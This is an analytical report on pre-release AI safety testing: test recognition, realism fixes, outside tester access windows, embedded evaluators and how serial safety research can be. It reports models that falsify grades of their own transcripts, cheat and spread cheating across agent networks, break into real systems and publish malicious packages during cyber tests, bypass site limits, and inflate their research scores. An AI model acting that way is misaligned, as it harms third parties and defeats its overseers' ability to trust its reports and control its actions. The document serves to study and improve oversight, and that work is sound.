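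Telling the models only that the situation was a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose substantially improved the results, and telling them a false purpose made the results substantially worse. A test that a model misunderstands could therefore delay a release while engineers try to fix a problem that rarely occurs in practice.

The experiment by peralice seems to conflict with this, since a single line about a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, though Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. But the line also mentioned that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which hints at its purpose. That hint or the newer model may explain the difference. The result comes from one artificial scenario and a couple of days' work, so it is better evidence that the effect can be large than of how large it usually is.

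#### Making tests harder to recognise

Petri 2.0 uses more realistic scenarios to make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic rewrote scenarios with more specific names, places and background, and added a classifier that sends the auditor's messages back for rewriting if they look implausible. On Claude models, the rewritten scenarios reduced spoken recognition of tests by a median of 21.7 per cent, the classifier by 37.2 per cent, and the two together by 47.3 per cent. Unspoken recognition may also have fallen, but Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much.

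To make the temptations less obvious, the researchers placed them later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Some models then missed them, so the scenario no longer tested the choice it was meant to test. The rate of drastic unrequested actions fell for several models, apparently because of these misses. If a model overlooks the temptation in half of 30,000 trials, the developer has only 15,000 useful trials, and the upper bound on the rate of such actions is twice as high. A team should therefore count how often the model noticed the temptation, as well as how often it gave in.

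Some clues can't be removed without ruining the test. For example, a scenario about abuse of power has to give the model some unusual power, which may itself seem suspicious.

Developers can also test a model while altering its internal activity. During its audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed one of the model's internal representations of being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. In the passage that Ivanov quotes, the resulting rate was higher than the ordinary rate for Claude Opus 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. This gives a developer a rough idea of how much its normal tests might understate misaligned behaviour. Researchers have to find the right representation again for each new model, so the method adds some work that must wait for the final candidate or a late checkpoint.

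### When a model helps to assess itself

A team in a hurry will want help from the most capable model available, which is often the one being tested. Anthropic, under time pressure, had Opus 4.6 debug the evaluations used to test it. A misaligned model in that role might weaken a test or leave an unfavorable result out of a summary.

Researchers have seen models do something similar in experiments. Apollo Research asked OpenAI's o3 to grade a transcript in which o3 had deliberately underperformed on another test. Apollo told o3 that it would not be deployed if the underperformance was discovered. In rare cases, o3 believed the developers' assurance that they could not check its reasoning and deliberately gave a false grade. In others, it answered honestly only because it had correctly guessed that the grading was a test. Anthropic has since collected case studies in which models mislabelled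 a transcript, protected another model or tried to shape an evaluation.

These situations are artificial and don't show that models often sabotage real assessments. Still, a developer can reduce the risk with little effort by finishing and locking the test software before the final candidate exists, using an older model or another company's model as the judge, and having people regrade a random sample. An older judge may overlook subtle failures by a more capable model, so using both kinds of judge is safer than relying on one. People should also choose the sample, since a model that selects the cases for review could leave out the incriminating ones.

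### When agents work together

Most automated tests examine one copy of a model at a time. When many agents work together, one of them may cheat and the others may copy it.

Suppose one agent in 1,000 cheats when it works alone, and that in a network every agent copies the first cheat it sees. In a network of 250 agents, there is about a 22 per cent chance (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰) that at least one starts cheating, in which case all 250 cheat.

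A test of single agents could therefore give an accurate, low failure rate that is a poor guide to how a team behaves. The 3/n formula has to count a whole network as one trial, because agents that influence one another are not independent. To show that fewer than one network in 10,000 develops a cheating problem, a developer would need to test 30,000 networks, or 7.5 million agents. If the developer could run only 1,000 agents at a time and each network took an hour, this would take more than 300 days.

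Evaluators could save compute by deliberately putting one cheating agent into each network and measuring how far the cheating spreads. A few hundred networks might be enough to show what happens once cheating starts, though this wouldn't show how often it starts. Petri 2.0's new scenarios about collusion between agents are a useful start, but a conversation between a few simulated agents may not reproduce what happens among hundreds.

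### Safe tests and realistic tests

Automated tests can also harm people outside them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional computer system and find hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

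In six of the roughly 141,000 runs reviewed, models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Opus 4.7 extracted passwords and reached a database, and continued after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was not, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

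Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By 31 August it had resumed its own tests and those by outside partners, so the interruption lasted at most 39 days. That maximum is more than 30 times the length of the 30-hour test in the earlier example.

The company now asks every outside partner that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow certain rules. By default, the tests run in a sealed environment without internet access, and someone verifies this before each evaluation. Prompts must tell the model which actions are forbidden, rather than claim they are impossible. A monitor watches each run and stops it if the model leaves the permitted area. Partners should also check that each task is solvable, because models often look for forbidden ways to complete a task when the intended one is blocked.

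Testers can prepare most of this early. But under one rule, the model under test should first try to break out of the environment under close supervision. That step has to wait for the model itself, though testers could use a late checkpoint to find most of the weaknesses in advance.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a second group of incidents, this time in everyday tasks such as web searches and filling in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

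- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the practical harm minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

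*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the suspension will last until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Until then, any test that needs the live web has to wait or use a substitute.

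A substitute for the live web is safer but less realistic. A team can save copies of websites, but a model that follows an unexpected link will find nothing. The team can also have another model invent the pages, but those pages may contradict each other and reveal the test. Anthropic thinks clear limits in the prompt might have prevented some of the October incidents, but real users give vague instructions every day, so a model that behaves well in tests with clear limits may not behave well in ordinary use.

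Fully realistic tests have their own dangers. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a cyber test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. For cyber tests that need the internet, Anthropic now works with testers to find out whether the testers can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted area.

A developer could run most of its trials offline and the rest on the live web under this kind of monitoring, using the same tasks in both. If the model broke a rule in 2 per cent of the offline trials and 6 per cent of the live ones, the offline results would understate the problem about threefold, and the developer could set a stricter pass mark for the next checkpoint's offline test. It would have to repeat the comparison for new kinds of task and new models, because either could change the ratio.

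## Giving outside testers enough time

In the invented schedule, outside testers had 20 days with a model. Real testers often get about a week, and sometimes only three days. These testers, who work for nonprofits, companies and government institutes, can find problems that a developer's own staff overlook, and the public has more reason to believe a safety claim that someone else has checked. But the developer decides when their access starts, and they usually have to finish by the release date.

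### What testers need before they can start

Testers need a contract before they start work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms. Testers sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves anything they publish. OpenAI offers all testers payment, though some decline it, and payment never depends on the results. Lawyers can agree on these terms months ahead because they don't need a finished model to do so. Developers that want to vet individual testers can also do that early.

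Outside testers also need secure access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With *black-box* access, testers send prompts and read the answers. *Grey-box* access also lets them see some of the model's internal signals and train it on their own data. *White-box* access gives them full access to the internals. Deeper access makes dangerous abilities harder to miss, but it takes longer to set up safely. The developer can build and test the connection with an older model first.

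Testers also need information about the model, such as its standing instructions, its tools and the developer's own test results. Some of this information exists before training starts. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that developers share the expected end date of training, the expected level of capability, the names of the outside testers and the number of weeks each will get. Government institutes could then reserve staff, which might speed up the tests. A developer could keep the dates from rivals by sharing them only with governments and contracted testers.

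Outside testers only have to wait for a stable version of the model, because they may have to start again if the developer changes the model halfway through a test.

Preparation helps outside testers most when time is short. Suppose they have five days and spend one getting access to work, one adapting their tools and one writing up. That leaves two days for testing. If they had sorted out access and tools on an older model, they could test for up to four days without delaying the release. With 20 days of access, the same preparation would raise testing time only from 17 days to 19.

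### Documented access times

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects statements about access from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* adds GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. The last column of the table converts each period into weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

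| Model | Tester | Documented time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days of access to an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release | 15 of a possible 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Access from seven days before release | 5 |
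| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days with a near-final version | 3 |

Two standards recommend much longer testing periods. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 reached a tester 20 weekdays before release, and METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results about a week before release.

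The examples in the table may not be typical, because many developers don't publish how long testers had. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also finds that outside access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

The standards also allow shorter tests in some cases. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update, and a developer that releases a model every month could hardly give each one a separate four-week test. These reasons don't justify a shorter test for Astra, which OpenAI itself had placed at its highest level of cyber ability.

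Testers may get fewer days of useful work than days of access. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week with Opus 4.5 and spent at least two or three days of it attacking the model. Apollo had three days of access but could read Astra's reasoning on only two of them. The number of testers also matters, since ten people can do more in three days than two can in a week. But extra staff can't always make up for a short window. If testers find a bug in a long test on the last day, they have no time to run it again. Charnock and colleagues think testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

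With Astra, OpenAI may have made a much better-behaved model and been unable to show it. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples. Because of this and the three-day testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Seven months earlier, Apollo had declined to assess Opus 4.6 for similar reasons.

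### The reported cuts in OpenAI's testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. The newspaper also reported criticism that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that automation and other improvements had made its tests faster, that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

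The published record partly supports the newspaper's account. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Testers of GPT-4o had various versions for about two and a half months before launch. By September 2024, METR had only six days with o1-preview. METR later had two to three weeks with o3, longer than the newspaper's figure, but testing time can vary between groups.

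Access improved for a while after the report. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of AI companies, OpenAI said that o3's outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR then got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The improvement did not last for every tester. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and Apollo had three with Astra.

OpenAI's reply would be convincing if outside testers had done most of their work on checkpoints and used the last few days only to confirm their results. There are some signs of this. Testers had access to GPT-4o at several stages of training, Microsoft's security testers spent several weeks on multiple checkpoints of GPT-5, and Apollo compared a late version of GPT-5.5 with earlier ones. But for most models in the table, the documented time covers the whole test. Automation can't explain much of the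 fall in testing time either, because testers still need time to design a test, however fast it runs. On balance, the record up to autumn 2026 shows that each model received less outside testing, and that some testing ran in parallel with development, mainly at OpenAI.

### Sending testers an earlier checkpoint

OpenAI could probably have given Apollo much longer with Astra without changing the release date. Its staff had early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities on 7 August, and the system card followed on 3 September. If Apollo had received a checkpoint on 7 August, it would have had 19 weekdays instead of three. Apollo could have spent the first 16 finding out how the model recognised tests and building more realistic ones, and the last three repeating the important tests on the near-final version.

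The main risk of testing any checkpoint is that the model changes before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that this can happen even during a 20-day test. Outside testers can reuse their tests, but they need a few days with the final candidate to check the scores.

Early access also gives secrets more time to leak. With grey-box access, a tester could work out details of the model's design from the probabilities it gives to each word. A version without safeguards could help a dishonest tester plan a cyberattack. Besides keeping the model on its own servers, a developer can record what testers do and close their accounts automatically. OpenAI had a further reason for caution in August, when it was still tightening security after its models broke into Hugging Face. But that work also covered its own staff's use of the models, and outside testers could have worked in the same secured environment.

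### Putting evaluators inside the company

The other way to gain time is to have outside evaluators work at the company all year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this in September and compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. These *embedded evaluators* have access similar to an employee's and can examine training and company procedures as well as finished models.

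The arrangement removes much of the preparation before each test, because the contracts, accounts and background knowledge are already in place. It also covers dangers that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that final tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

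Anthropic has moved fairly quickly. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the evaluators' conclusions.

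METR published its first results three weeks later, and they are an encouraging sign of its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check such judgements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

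The review also came almost four months after the date it covers. Embedded evaluators can start earlier than other testers, but they can inform a release decision only if they finish before it is made.

#### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. In November the company signed agreements with four groups:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) plans to examine whether models try to undermine human control during training, tests and internal deployment.
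- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints and monitoring records.
- **Transluce** will carry out its six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These periods are far longer than the ones in the table. Four months is about 85 weekdays, while Apollo had three weekdays for Astra. Apollo and METR will also see models during training, so this testing clearly runs in parallel with development. But the time covers several models and questions, and a model could still be released to the public before the evaluators have studied it closely.

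The access is also narrower than Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can use a handful of models, and OpenAI decides on requests for more and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't warn the public about such a model before its release. But it can warn the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also finds the pilot much more restrictive than the promise.

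The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and other companies signed in September, commits them to less than Altman promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises it as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but argues that the pilot falls short of employee-level access.

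#### Independence and leaks

An evaluator who spends months at a company may come to depend on its goodwill. Anthropic's criteria therefore exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot. Accenture's independence is harder to judge because it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

Developers' control over what testers publish is another danger, though the terms have improved. Under the contracts OpenAI described in 2025, testers needed its written approval to publish results from unreleased models. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to an unpublished draft from one review, although METR's conclusions did not change. Apollo says that under the 2026 pilot, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo can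 explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Evaluators who work for several developers could also accidentally reveal one developer's secrets to another. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Using separate teams would reduce this risk, but few people have the necessary skills. A single team that knows both companies can also more easily notice when one has weaker protections than the other.

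A less intrusive option is to assess a whole company at regular intervals. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, about as long as the EU code recommends for testing a model. It covered each company's most capable internal models and didn't delay any release, because it wasn't tied to one. However, a model finished in April would have to wait for the next assessment.

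### Government access before release

Governments also test models before release. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow such tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from across the government can take part, and they may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that private testers don't. But involving more agencies gives more people access to a dangerous version of the model.

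An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release. This could satisfy the 20-day standard, since 30 days usually include 21 or 22 weekdays. The effect on the release date depends on which version of the model the government accepts. In the earlier schedule, a developer whose checkpoint results hold can release 22 days after the candidate is ready. If the government insists on the final candidate and uses all 30 days, the release will be eight days later. If it accepts a checkpoint from eight days before the end of training, followed by the candidate, the release is not delayed further.

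Developers can't plan for this without knowing the rules. The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing. It adds that companies left out of the briefing might struggle to decide whether to take part. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to release the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the government's tests would help developers train models to pass them, but the length of the review and the model version required don't need the same protection.

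Government reviewers can also influence who gets access to a model. In June, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, and Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). A developer that knew about such a request in advance could submit its list of partners while the model was still in training. Otherwise, approvals would start only when the model was ready, and customers would have to wait.

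## Doing safety research before the capabilities it applies to

Testers and engineers can only use methods that already exist. Apollo Research declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 partly because it had no experiments ready that would work on a model that recognises tests. Delays caused by missing methods are the hardest to plan for, because nobody knows how long it will take to invent one. Rearranging the tasks in the earlier schedule saved about seven weeks, but finding a new way to inspect or supervise a model could take years.

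Researchers can begin safety research long before the models it applies to exist. The value of starting early depends on whether a larger staff could catch up later and whether findings from today's models will hold for much stronger ones. Both points are disputed.

### Research that does not need the future model

Some theory, such as the earlier formula for the number of trials, applies however capable the model is. But later models may violate the formula's assumptions, as agents that copy one another already do.

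Most safety research consists of experiments on existing models, in the hope that the results carry over to later models. Sometimes they do, as when OpenAI reused much of its work on GPT-3.

Other faults are too rare or too well hidden in existing models to study, so researchers can deliberately train a model to have one. They call the result a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. For example, they might train a small model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Because they know the fault is there and what triggers it, they can measure how often a detection method finds it and whether further training removes it.

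Researchers test whether the method will transfer by planting the same fault in larger models. Suppose, with invented figures, that it catches 96 per cent of planted faults in the smallest model, 92 per cent in one ten times larger and 84 per cent in one ten times larger again. These results should worry a developer because the share of missed faults doubles at each step. If the trend continued, the method would miss about a third of them in the next model. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that develop unnoticed over months of training, in which case these scores overstate how well the method would catch real ones.

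People may also have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers can rehearse this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model answers a set of questions, making some mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those answers. They train a second copy of the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. The usual measure of success is

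share of the gap recovered = (strong model's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60, the strong model 75 and the second copy 80, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75 per cent. Zero would mean it did no better than its supervisor. Researchers can test for transfer here too by widening the gap between the two models and checking whether the recovered share falls. One important difference from the real problem is that a weak model's mistakes may not resemble people's. A strong model can probably learn to ignore random slips more easily than an error that its supervisors always make.

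In 2026 AI agents did some of this research themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes in its list of experiments the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which agents worked in parallel to improve the training of a stronger model under a weaker one's supervision. The agents did better than a limited human comparison, as measured by the resulting model's performance. This is good evidence that agents can improve a supervision method when they have a score to aim at, but weaker evidence about future systems, because the score measures only the models in the experiment.

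### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that some safety research has to start early because no later effort could make up the time. His toy model supposes that making artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years because the work must be done in sequence.

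With *n* researchers, the whole programme takes

years = the larger of 25 and 1,000/n.

| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |

Adding staff shortens the work a great deal until there are 40 people. Four of them work on the long pieces, which take 25 years, and each of the others finishes five short pieces in that time. Adding more people doesn't finish the work any sooner. In the terms of the critical path method, the long pieces have no float, so any delay to them delays the end, while a short piece can start 20 years late without doing so.

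Soares concluded that research advancing both capabilities and safety can make success impossible even if it helps safety more. Some researchers defend such work on the grounds that it does. Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the long pieces will take 25. A project completes all 900 years of the shareable work, which is nine tenths of the research, but brings AGI forward by two years. AGI then arrives a year before the long pieces are finished.

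He does not offer the numbers as estimates, though he considers even 25 years fairly fast for the work he has in mind. He thinks it is easy to divide the work of observing existing systems among many people, but not the work of finding the right concepts. General relativity and modern algebraic geometry each seem to have needed somebody to spend years rethinking the foundations, and a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation that learned the old framework young enough to replace it. Soares has also observed that talented newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research directions, so having four times as many researchers does not mean any one direction is finished in a quarter of the time.

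The argument is encouraging for a developer with little money, because in the toy model a tenth of the minimum staff, or four people, can keep the long pieces on schedule if they start now and nobody moves them to something more urgent.

### Is safety research harder to share out?

Paul Christiano doubts that safety research is harder to do in parallel than capability research, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer, started a discussion of the same question. The comparison matters because Soares's conclusion depends on how much sequential work remains in both fields. If capability research had 30 years of sequential work left and safety research had 25, safety would finish first however many people joined either side. The toy model is alarming only if capability research has little sequential work left, which is roughly what people believe when they expect larger versions of existing models to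 reach AGI.

Other fields give some reason for optimism. Medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess have improved mostly through many small advances that work well together, and new approaches only occasionally make years of earlier work in such fields useless. Engineering has also often sped up a great deal in wartime, when governments hired more engineers.

Defenders of the toy model answer that engineers in those fields already knew what they were trying to build. They think researchers do not yet understand how to align a very capable system even in principle, and that thousands of engineers could help with the details once somebody has worked that out.

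Developers may not need the complete theory, however. They could use methods that are good enough for the next model, use that model to improve the methods, and repeat this with each generation. This would break a 25-year project into short ones, but it works only while the methods stay ahead of the models. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had to stop training to repair their safety measures, which suggests that the methods are already only slightly ahead.

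Which pieces of safety research will take longest is also hard to predict. A problem can seem to need deep theory until somebody solves it with a simple experiment, so having many people try different approaches may be the fastest way to find the real obstacles.

Historians of the field could narrow the dispute by tracing the earlier results that important safety and capabilities results depended on, and measuring how many years each chain took. If the safety chains took no more years than the capabilities chains, Christiano's doubt would look right. Historians could also check whether particular problems were solved faster after the teams working on them grew. Anthropic's transfer of technical staff to safety and security work in 2026 is a natural experiment. If the company's misuse classifiers improve quickly but its understanding of why models misbehave does not, that would fit Soares's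 division between work that can absorb new people and work that can't.

### Studying the wrong systems

Early researchers may also be studying systems that have too little in common with later ones. Amodei made a version of this objection in September 2026, when he explained why he had seen little sense in slowing AI development in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of much deception or hacking. Using them to study alignment, he said, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are different and calls them an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two with such models before AI reached critical levels of capability.

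Some technical evidence supports this view. Researchers could make little sense of the patterns learned by small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits, but they recognised many of the patterns learned by larger networks trained on photographs. Anyone who had studied only the small networks might have concluded that trying to interpret networks this way was hopeless.

But whether the comparison with bacteria holds depends on what researchers are studying. Biologists learned a great deal from bacteria about how genes work, since the basic code turned out to be much the same in people, but nothing about grief or ambition. Similarly, researchers could use a 2023 model to learn how training on human preferences goes wrong, and the lesson would apply to any later model trained the same way, but they could not learn much about how large groups of agents collude. Amodei was also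 arguing about whether to slow down in 2023, which is a separate question from whether that year's safety research was worth doing.

Soares answered the general argument well before Amodei's essay. He expects researchers to have very little time left if they wait until the dangerous systems exist, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, secrets leak, and excited people convince themselves it is fine to continue. More researchers would take an interest by then, but they couldn't speed up the parts of the research that take a long time.

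The two positions differ mainly over how much a year of research is worth at different times. If researchers learn twice as much in a year with advanced models as in a year with today's, they break even by giving up a year now for six months later. For experiments on deception, the later year may be worth far more than double. Theory hardly depends on having the model, so a year of it is worth about the same at either time, and the same trade would lose about six months of research.

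Recent models also show how a method, such as reading a model's written reasoning, can stop working. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Research on reading earlier models' reasoning therefore still applies, but the method catches less. This kind of failure is gradual, so a developer that tests the method on each new model has some time to prepare a replacement.

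### Can AI compress the serial work?

AI could change the toy model's time estimates because it can work faster as well as in greater numbers, whereas a thousand new human researchers would still think at human speed. An AI system that matched a good theorist but ran ten times as fast could in principle finish a 25-year piece of work in two and a half years. Some researchers think a speed-up of five to ten times is quite achievable for theory once AI reaches human level, but they are much less sure about thirty times.

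The people who direct the work would then set the limit, as Amdahl's rule implies. If they still had to do a tenth of it at their own speed, the piece would take

25 × (0.1 + 0.9/10) = 4.75 years,

and no AI, however fast, could bring it below two and a half. So it matters a great deal which parts of research AI can do.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could invent a new training method. They chose a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and gave the task to two models that had never seen the paper describing it. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method.

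GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the gain was 15 per cent of the human method's when training time was similar. Even this small gain seems to have come from the model's knowledge of older methods. Claude Fable 5 made no improvement.

Both models overstated their success. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, although they wrote in their notes that this would inflate their scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, picking the best of ten runs will make a useless method look about 1.5 points better than it is. In safety research, the same practice could make a worthless detector seem to work, so people would have to check every result before relying on it, which would take human time that the faster research was supposed to save.

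Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of the published method, so the models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for experiments and full web access. The human researchers then scored the two papers the agent wrote 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

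The agents did all the engineering without help but had trouble with judgement. They proposed sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human authors, then rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed their approach after that, and left more than half of the running budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

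Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the failures are in the skills that Soares's long pieces would need most, such as noticing that an approach is a dead end and starting again with a better idea. Where agents have beaten people, as in the experiment with weak supervisors, a program could score each attempt. On this evidence, AI can already take over much of the shareable 900 years, but much less of the remaining 100.

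According to The Decoder, Anthropic has stated that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions could include the most important ones. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, finds that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

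Capability research seems to need the missing skills less, because it has clear scores to improve. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in the company's safety policy.

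For safety research to be ready in time,

safety years ÷ safety speed-up < capability years ÷ capability speed-up.

Suppose that, before AI speeds up research, a dangerous capability is four years away and the research needed to control it takes three consecutive years. The safety research would finish a year early. If AI then doubles the pace of capability research alone, the capability arrives after two years and the safety research finishes a year late. To keep up, safety research would have to go at least one and a half times as fast. Some of it surely will, since safety teams use the same AI agents for their engineering, but a higher average speed won't help if the slowest part of the research doesn't speed up too.

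### Anthropic's shorter horizon for interpretability

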